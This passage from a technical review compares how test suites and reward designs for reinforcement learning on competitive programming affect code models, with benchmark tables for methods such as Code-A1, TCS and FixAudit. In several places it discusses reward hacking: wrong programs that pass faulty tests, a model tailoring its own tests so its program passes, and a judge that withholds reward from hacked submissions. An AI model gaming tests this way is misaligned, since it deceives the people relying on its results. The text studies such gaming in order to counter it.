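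*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a smaller model. Its method has a language model write input generators and keeps an input only if two trusted solutions agree on the output. It sends errors and disagreements back to the model for up to three rounds, but uses no incorrect solutions. Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% on LiveCodeBench before training, 57.3% after DAPO training with tests from the older TACO dataset, and 59.1% after DAPO training with the new tests. Both runs used 16 tests per problem. The better tests account for 1.8 of the 5 points gained.

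Here too, the problems may differ between the runs. The experimenters kept 3,000 problems for each run after dropping those that the untrained model never solved, as judged by that run's own tests. This removed from both runs any suites that reject everything, so the remaining 1.8 points probably reflect subtler errors in the tests, a different choice of problems, or both.

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, once on CodeContests+ and once on a version with their bug-exposing tests added. With five attempts per problem, the second model did better at every difficulty level on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. This is useful evidence that a higher TNR in particular helps training, because the added tests raised TNR by more than ten points and barely changed TPR.

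### A smaller gap with a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues compared more of these datasets on Qwen3-32B, a model that already reasons at length before it answers. They used GRPO with about 40 tests per problem in every run. The Codeforces figure is the share of past human contestants whom the model outperformed in simulated contests:

| Tests | Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
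| HardTests method | Pass or fail | 65.25% | 91.35 |
| CodeContests+ | Pass or fail | 65.41% | 91.45 |
| Tests a model wrote directly | Pass or fail | 65.75% | 91.70 |
| CodeContests-O | Pass or fail | 66.21% | 91.81 |
| RobustTests | Pass or fail | 67.84% | 93.97 |
| RobustTests | Graded | 68.39% | 94.67 |

The paper's headline gain of three points is the difference between CodeContests+ and the last row, which uses both different tests and a different reward. With the same pass-or-fail reward, RobustTests leads CodeContests+ by 2.43 points and CodeContests-O by 1.63. The comparison has no score for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much any of these runs improved it.

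Zhang and colleagues also tested the two main steps of RobustTests separately. Selecting 40 varied tests from CodeContests+, without adding any, gave 66.91%, and adding new tests without the careful selection gave 66.82%. If the first result holds up, choosing well among the old tests helped at least as much in this experiment as using all of CodeContests-O.

CodeContests-O leads CodeContests+ by only 0.80 points here, compared with 4.96 in the experiment by Cai and colleagues. The two experiments differ in nearly everything else:

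| | Cai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen3-32B |
| Training problems | About 11,700 | About 3,300 of middling difficulty |
| CodeContests+ tests per problem | 97 | About 40 |
| Programs per group | 4 | 8 |
| Longest answer | 16,000 tokens | 38,912 tokens |
| Lead of CodeContests-O | 4.96 points | 0.80 points |

The choice of problems is one plausible reason. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that Qwen3-32B solved in between 20% and 90% of ten trials, as judged by the CodeContests+ tests. This would exclude any problem whose CodeContests+ suite rejects every solution or accepts nearly all of them. The filter therefore removed many of the worst CodeContests+ suites but did not check for bad suites in CodeContests-O.

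The stronger model may also have needed good tests less, since false positives make up a smaller share of the rewards when more of the programs are correct. Cutting CodeContests+ to 40 tests, however, should have widened the gap if it had any effect.

Noise could explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 167 problems in the last four of those months in *RefineRL*. The whole period probably has around 250, so 0.80 points is about two problems. Training on tests that a model wrote directly, without a generator, also gave slightly higher scores than training on either CodeContests+ or HardTests. Either large inputs matter less for this model than expected, or differences of half a point are too small to interpret.

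### Rewards for passing some of the tests

With a pass-or-fail reward, one faulty test can take the whole reward away from a correct program. The graded reward in RobustTests gives some of it back:

```
passes every test:    1.1
passes no test:      -0.1
anything in between:  0.1 × share of tests passed
```

Suppose a suite of 40 tests includes an illegal one that every program fails. Two of eight programs are correct and pass the other 39 tests, while the other six programs pass 20 each. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight zero, so the model learns nothing. The graded reward gives 0.0975 to the correct programs and 0.05 to the others. The gap is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as with perfect tests.

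The same magnification can favour the wrong program. Suppose no program in the group is correct. One uses brute force and passes 36 tests but fails on the large inputs. The other seven use the right method but fail 30 tests because of a mistake in one line. The brute-force program gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get, and the seven that need a small fix get −0.38. If one of those seven had been correct, its reward of 1.1 would have been so much higher than the others that the brute-force program's advantage would have fallen to −0.22. The large bonus for a full pass therefore confines most of the harm to groups in which no program passes every test.

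Grading does nothing about false positives, since a wrong program that passes every test still earns 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues tried both rewards on three sets of tests:

| Tests | Pass or fail | Graded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 66.30% | 0.89 |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% | 0.55 |
| RobustTests without its validator | 66.02% | 67.21% | 1.19 |

The gain is largest without the validator, when more of the tests are illegal. This fits the idea that a graded reward reduces the harm from false negatives, although the evidence is only three differences of about a point. Setting the partial credit to zero lowered the score, and any scale from 0.05 to 0.20 worked about equally well. CodeContests+ with the graded reward scored about the same as CodeContests-O with the ordinary one (66.30% and 66.21%), so in this setting changing the reward formula helped about as much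 as refining the tests. Zhang and colleagues report no run that combined the graded reward with the refined tests.

Other experiments are less favourable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used the plain share of tests passed as the reward, with no bonus for passing them all. They trained on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, an interview-practice site, and tested on 403 others. RLOO in the table is a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

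| Model and algorithm | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% |

In the first comparison, partial credit sped up early training, but the pass-or-fail run caught up. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, partial credit was about two points worse in all four comparisons. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to pass-or-fail after the first third of training.

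To find out why, Li, Liu and colleagues looked at 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test. A language model compared each program with a correct solution and judged whether it needed a small repair or had taken a wrong approach, such as brute force. Both kinds of program appeared on 318 of the problems, and on 116 of those the best wrong-approach program passed more tests than the best repairable one. On 225 of the 392, the reward pushed the model towards some wrong-approach program and away from a repairable one. One task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies the whole grid into a single huge integer and then divides, and it passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time.

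Easy tests make this worse. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind CodeContests+) measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test in the TACO dataset. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs passed each one over 80% of the time. A program can earn most of the partial credit on these problems by passing the easy tests, without attempting the difficult cases. The paper's method, VeRPO, gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, reduces the weight of tests that are about equally hard, and adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite.

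The models had up to four attempts per problem during training. On a set of Codeforces problems, they scored 31.61% with a pass-or-fail reward, 29.41% with a reward equal to the unweighted share of tests passed, 35.75% with that share combined with the whole-suite reward, and 40.44% with VeRPO. VeRPO's lead of 8.83 points over pass-or-fail was its largest on any of the benchmarks. With a single attempt in both training and testing, its average lead was 1.26 points. VeRPO's weighting also carries a risk, because a faulty test can look like a very hard one. If every program fails the faulty test, it doesn't add to any program's reward. But if a few wrong programs happen to produce its meaningless expected output, they earn unusually large credit.

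The strongest result for partial credit comes from Fu and colleagues, who used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-2507 on 4,500 HardTests problems and on prompts asking it to improve its own earlier solutions. Their reward is the square of the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure. On LiveCodeBench problems from two periods, the untrained model scored 62.65% and 55.21%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised these scores only to 64.22% and 55.36%, while a linear reward raised them to 68.23% and 59.86%, and the squared reward to 70.40% and 61.57%.

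These gains are hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3-4B above, but the tests may explain part of the difference. The LeetCode tests in the other study had been checked against known solutions, so there may have been few false negatives whose effect the reward could soften, whereas estimates of how many correct solutions HardTests rejects range from 2% to 32%. The pass-or-fail run by Fu and colleagues also barely improved on the untrained model, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. In any case, their reward protects poorly against faulty tests because it depends on the order of the tests. With 40 tests, an illegal test takes away 5% of a correct program's reward if it comes last and all of it if it comes first.

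Partial credit is now also used for agents that work on whole software projects. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for each requested change but drops to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 tests of new behaviour scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores zero. Partial credit therefore limits the effect of errors only in the tests of new behaviour, since one unreliable test of existing behaviour can still reduce the reward to zero.

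### How a leading contest model was trained

Better rewards can improve a model only as much as reinforcement learning contributes to it, and in one leading system that was not much. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then trained it with GRPO on 2,847 problems. The reward was 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of available points on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the share of problems solved on the other two benchmarks:

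| Stage | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After GRPO | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

GRPO without the fine-tuning raised the IOI score only to 24.9% in 30 steps. Ficek and colleagues suspect that the pass-or-fail reward limited the gains, because it provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails and gives only a single number for an answer of up to 255,000 tokens. They did not test a graded reward.

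Their 550-billion-parameter model was not trained with reinforcement learning on code at this stage, partly because of the cost, but it started from a checkpoint that NVIDIA calls its "RLVR teacher". A version adapted for the 2026 IOI scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run under contest conditions, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27.

Tests still mattered in this pipeline. The team kept a problem only if its tests gave consistent verdicts on reference and generated solutions. On the 2025 IOI problems, the models also used the scores of earlier submissions to improve their next ones, which raised the larger model's score from 343.9 points after the first round of ten submissions to 502.0 after the fifth.

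## Test generators that are trained alongside the model

Every training run in the previous section kept its test suite unchanged. The policy's mistakes change as it learns, so a suite that caught nearly all of them at the start may miss more later.

Models that learn to write tests have a similar problem when they are trained on a fixed collection of buggy programs. *ATGen* (2025) calls this a "fixed-difficulty ceiling." Its training method samples new programs during training and replaces old ones in the collection with wrong programs that are harder to catch.

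Researchers can update the tests at different times. Cai and colleagues revise the generator before training and then keep it fixed. Researchers can also write new tests between rounds of training, aimed at the policy's current mistakes, or train a test-writing model by reinforcement learning so that the tests can change at every step.

Tests can be revised before training without relying on human mistakes. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per problem from eight language models and had another model write tests aimed at them. Over three rounds, the average suite grew from 11 tests to 35, and the share of programs that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Training on the finished suites raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.2 points. To remove faulty tests, they dropped any test that fewer than 10% of the programs passed. This also removes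 valid tests that catch a bug shared by more than 90% of the programs.

### Test Cases Scaling

Test Cases Scaling (TCS), Xu and colleagues' method, trains one model as both solver and verifier. The solver writes programs. The verifier reads a problem and a candidate program, then writes one test, consisting of an input and the expected output.

The candidates come from a buffer of the solver's recent programs. TCS deletes each program after a set number of training steps, so the verifier always trains on programs similar to those the solver currently writes.

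In the first stage, any program that runs can enter the buffer. The verifier gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution's output matches the verifier's prediction, and 0 if it doesn't or if the test is copied from an example in the problem statement. Once about 75% of the tests are right, TCS empties the buffer and starts the second stage, which admits only programs that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. The verifier now gets 1 only if its predicted output is right and the candidate program gives a different output, crashes or runs out of time.

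TCS rewards the solver using the dataset's fixed tests, never the generated ones. This limits what TCS can do about false positives. A wrong program that passes all the dataset's tests keeps its reward and can't enter the second-stage buffer, so the second stage doesn't train the verifier to expose it.

Xu and colleagues trained on 6,318 problems from TACO, each with at least 50 tests. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. "With selection" means that the model wrote 16 programs per problem for TACO or 32 for LiveCodeBench, wrote one test for each program, and submitted the program that passed the most tests:

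| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, with selection | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.36% | 18.67% | 28.56% | 43.01% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed examples | 18.92% | 27.32% | 32.14% | 44.67% |
| TCS | 24.09% | 35.35% | 37.03% | 48.79% |

The fixed examples in the second row included tests that break particular wrong programs. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute TCS's lead to online reinforcement learning, in which the examples change as the solver does. But the fine-tuned model learned by imitating a larger model's answers, so the two rows differ in training method as well as in whether the examples change. Running TCS with a frozen buffer would separate the two effects.

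A second experiment, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, shows what each job contributes:

| Trained by reinforcement learning to write | TACO, one attempt | TACO, with selection | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 11.16% | 11.92% | 18.53% | 21.05% |
| Tests | 7.85% | 15.35% | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both (TCS) | 12.31% | 20.52% | 20.63% | 27.47% |

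Training the model to write both programs and tests raised its single-attempt score by only one or two points. The gain was much larger when the model used its tests to choose among several of its programs.

The second stage follows the same pattern. Practice at breaking wrong programs improved the 7B model's tests but apparently not the programs it writes. On TACO, its single attempts scored 24.23% after the first stage alone and 24.09% after both stages. When public and generated tests were used together to choose among 16 programs, the score rose from 36.70% after the first stage to 39.40% after both.

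Results from a related method, CoVer, support the idea that learning to write tests can make a model slightly better at programming even if the tests used for reward never change. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) describes the method, which also trains one model to write both programs and tests and scores the programs on the dataset's tests. A 7B model trained this way averaged 35.94% across five benchmarks, compared with 33.51% when trained only to write programs. The gap is about four times the difference between two independent runs of the full method.

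CoVer samples 16 programs and measures the quality of each by the share of the dataset's tests it passes. It then rewards a generated test according to how much the test's results reveal about that quality. A test gets no reward if every program passes it or if worse programs are more likely to pass it than better ones. Nunez and Najafirad also tried a simpler reward for any test that all the correct programs pass, which a trivial test can get. With that reward, the average fell to 33.91%.

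### Code-A1

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than CodeContests+, does use generated tests to reward the coder. If one model writes both the program and the tests, and can read the program while writing the tests, it could write only tests that the program passes. Hiding the program keeps it from tailoring the tests this way, but then it can't aim them at particular bugs.

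Code-A1 avoids this by training two separate models with opposed rewards. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass more tests, and the test model gets a higher reward when those programs fail.

At each step of Code-A1, the code model writes eight programs for a problem. The test model reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests. Each test is a function call with a predicted answer. Code-A1 then runs every call on the reference solution and discards duplicates and calls that crash. If only the predicted answer is wrong, Code-A1 corrects it and keeps the test for scoring the code model, but the test still counts as invalid in the test model's reward.

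Tests that programs fail go into a store called the Mistake Book. Each failure adds one to a test's count and each pass subtracts one, and the test leaves the store when its count reaches zero. When a problem has stored tests, the code model's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones. The test model's reward for a suite is

```
reward = α × V + (1 - α) × D

D = (H - N + 1) / 2    if the problem has stored tests
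D = 1 - N              otherwise
```

V is the share of the new tests that are valid, N is the program's pass rate on the new tests, and H is its pass rate on the stored ones. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. If a program passes 60% of the stored tests, three possible suites would earn:

| New suite | V | N | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five valid tests, all passed | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Five valid tests, three failed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
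| Five wrong answers, all corrected, and all five tests failed | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Both parts of the reward are needed. With α at 1, the test model wrote trivial tests. With α at 0, it was not rewarded for predicting the right answers, and training became unstable.

One problem in the paper asks for every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. An early program passed all the dataset's tests but sometimes listed the same set twice. The trained test model learned to write inputs that expose the bug, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0. TCS leaves false positives like this program out of its second stage.

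Wang, Yan and colleagues trained on 9,688 problems from KodCode and averaged the code models' scores on three benchmarks of short Python functions:

| Source of the reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| One model for both jobs, programs hidden | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

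Code-A1 leads the dataset's own tests by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points. The paper calls those tests human-annotated, but the KodCode paper's title describes the dataset as synthetic, so this may not be a comparison with human work. The leads are also small, and the paper reports only one score for each setting, so repeated training runs would be useful.

The changing tests helped only when the test model could see the programs and the Mistake Book was included. For the 1.5B model, hiding the programs lowered the average to 55.00%, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78%, both below the 56.23% from the dataset's fixed tests.

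Freezing the tests kept most of the gain. Wang, Yan and colleagues had the trained 1.5B test model write a suite for each problem, then used those fixed suites to train a new code model. That model reached 56.75%, 0.20 points below the full method and 0.52 above the dataset's tests. The result suggests that the benefit comes mainly from a better test model and that its tests don't need to keep changing. But the test model had learned by competing against a code model that was also being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a test model trained on a fixed set of programs would do as well.

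### A reward that requires validity first

Code-A1 gives some reward for difficult tests with wrong answers. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, give none. Their system, FixAudit, trains one model as a Fixer, which repairs programs, and an Auditor, which writes tests to break them. Training has four stages:

1. The model learns to predict what programs print and what the correct output should be.
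2. The Fixer learns to repair a program that fails a known test, without breaking anything that already worked.
3. The Auditor learns to write tests that break the repaired programs.
4. The Fixer trains again, using the Auditor's new tests.

The tests therefore change between rounds of the Fixer's training. The third stage multiplies the Auditor's reward by a validity score, which is 1 if the reference solution produces the predicted output and 0 if it doesn't. A valid test earns credit for breaking the current program and for breaking other attempted repairs of the same problem. A valid test that breaks no program also earns zero, so few tests would earn anything without the second source of credit.

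In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the closest integer to X that isn't on a list, choosing the smaller if two are equally close. The first repair considered only positive numbers, which was enough to pass the public tests. The Auditor proposed X = 1 with 1 on the list. The right answer is 0, but the program printed 2. The Fixer then corrected this by changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0".

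Even after this training, many of the Auditor's tests were wrong. Tang and colleagues checked the tests it wrote while solving benchmark problems:

| | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests checked | 1,039 | 541 |
| Invalid | 254 | 158 |
| Valid and exposed a bug | 134 | 173 |
| Valid but exposed no bug | 651 | 210 |

A program fails an invalid test unless it produces the wrong answer that the test expects. If most of the invalid tests caused a failure, a failed test on APPS was more likely to come from an invalid test than from a bug in the program.

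The Auditor's test therefore serves as a hint for the Fixer. The Fixer's reward in the fourth stage depends on the dataset's hidden tests, and it can receive the full reward even when it fails the Auditor's test. The finished system solved an average of 34.66% of problems on four benchmarks, using up to 20 model calls per problem. When Tang and colleagues required the Fixer to pass the Auditor's test during training, the average fell to 31.07%.

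### What a reference solution can and cannot catch

TCS, Code-A1 and FixAudit all use a reference solution to check generated tests during training:

| Method | What scores the coder | Safeguard against bad tests | Reference solution needed for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | Dataset's tests | The reference solution must produce the predicted output | Yes |
| Code-A1 | Generated tests | The reference solution's output replaces wrong answers | Yes |
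| FixAudit | Dataset's tests | Invalid tests earn nothing, and the Fixer doesn't have to pass the tests | Yes |
| CoVer | Dataset's tests | Each test's results must agree with the dataset's tests | No, but it needs trusted tests |

The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a method can also avoid reference programs by relying on reference tests. Its example is CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). CURE uses known tests to help decide which generated programs are correct.

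None of the papers on the three methods that use a reference solution describes a separate input validator. A test writer could therefore be rewarded for finding illegal inputs that the reference solution and the candidate handle differently. An illegal input in a fixed suite is an isolated mistake, but reinforcement learning could make the test writer produce more of them. None of the papers measures whether this happens.

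Problems with several right answers create another loophole. In the Code-A1 example about sets of three numbers, the tests require the returned list to match the reference solution's list exactly. A correct program that returned the same sets in a different order would fail, and the test model would earn a reward for "breaking" it. The refinement loop can respond to this kind of error by revising the checker.

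**Shared blind spots** are harder to detect. If a coder and a test writer both misread a problem in the same way, the tests will accept the coder's mistake. Nunez and Najafirad warn that this could happen in any future version of CoVer that lacks trusted tests. A reference solution can correct a wrong expected output, but it can't add an input that the test writer never generates. Using separate models doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ. Code-A1, for example, starts both of its models from the same checkpoint.

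TCS and FixAudit write inputs as text and limit each answer to 8,192 tokens, so they probably miss many slow programs that only very large inputs would expose. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that learns to write a generator instead. The model receives two candidate solutions, can run them while it works, and must write a program that generates an input on which they behave differently. This lets a trained test writer produce large inputs. If the problem has only one right answer, a difference shows that at least one solution is wrong, but not which one.

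**Rewards are also harder to compare when the tests change.** In Code-A1, the test model writes different tests for each program in a group, so one of two equally flawed programs may get harder tests and a lower reward. A correct program should pass every valid test, so this mostly affects how incorrect programs rank against each other. The stored tests provide a common standard, but training made only three passes through the problems, and the store was empty on the first pass.

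The training curve also becomes less informative, because a fall in the pass rate may mean either that the policy got worse or that the tests got harder. Wang, Yan and colleagues could tell the difference because they also measured the policy on fixed benchmarks.

### Compared with the refinement loop

The refinement loop does its heavy computation once, before training, and anyone can then reuse the tests. A test generator trained alongside the model has to repeat its work in every training run. With 256 problems per step, Code-A1 generates up to about 82,000 tests per step, or 9 million over the 111 steps. Each test runs on the reference solution and on one program, which makes up to 18 million function calls, not counting stored tests. A single round of the refinement loop takes about 420 million program runs, though it covers far more solutions per problem.

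With a live test writer, though, writing the tests may take more compute than running them. For every program the code model writes, the test model writes eight suites. TCS needs less compute for this, since one test uses 22–34% as many tokens as one program. Its full training took about 720 H100 GPU-hours for the 1.5B model and 960 for the 7B model. There is no comparable figure for the refinement loop.

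A finished CodeContests-O suite is also easier to reproduce and inspect. A researcher can rerun the command behind a suspicious test, read the generator and see why a program failed. With Code-A1, a program's reward depends on the test model's weights at that step and on random sampling, so reproducing the reward later would require a record of every test. Code-A1 saves the Mistake Book after each step, but it doesn't include new tests that the program passed. TCS and FixAudit are easier to audit in this respect because they score the coder with fixed tests.

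A test writer that is trained alongside the coder can respond to errors that the coder has begun to exploit. This corrects the reward only if the new tests are used to score the coder, as they are in Code-A1 and in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025), which trains a test writer and a coder as opponents.

Another approach is to keep the suite fixed and check the programs that pass it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for software projects. A second model reads every submission that passes the tests, and any that it judges to be a successful hack receives no reward. Other model judges look for gaps in the tests and for hidden requirements that the task description doesn't support. People can still inspect the suite, but the rewards depend partly on a model's judgement.

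None of these studies directly compares a live test writer with the refinement loop. The closest evidence is the frozen-suite experiment in *Code-A1*, which used short Python functions, a 1.5B model and no refined generators. A direct test would train three copies of one policy on the same contest problems. One would use a fixed refined suite, another a refined suite that researchers revise once using the policy's own wrong programs, and the third a live test writer. All three would need the same reference solutions and computing budget, and a separate set of trusted tests would score the results.
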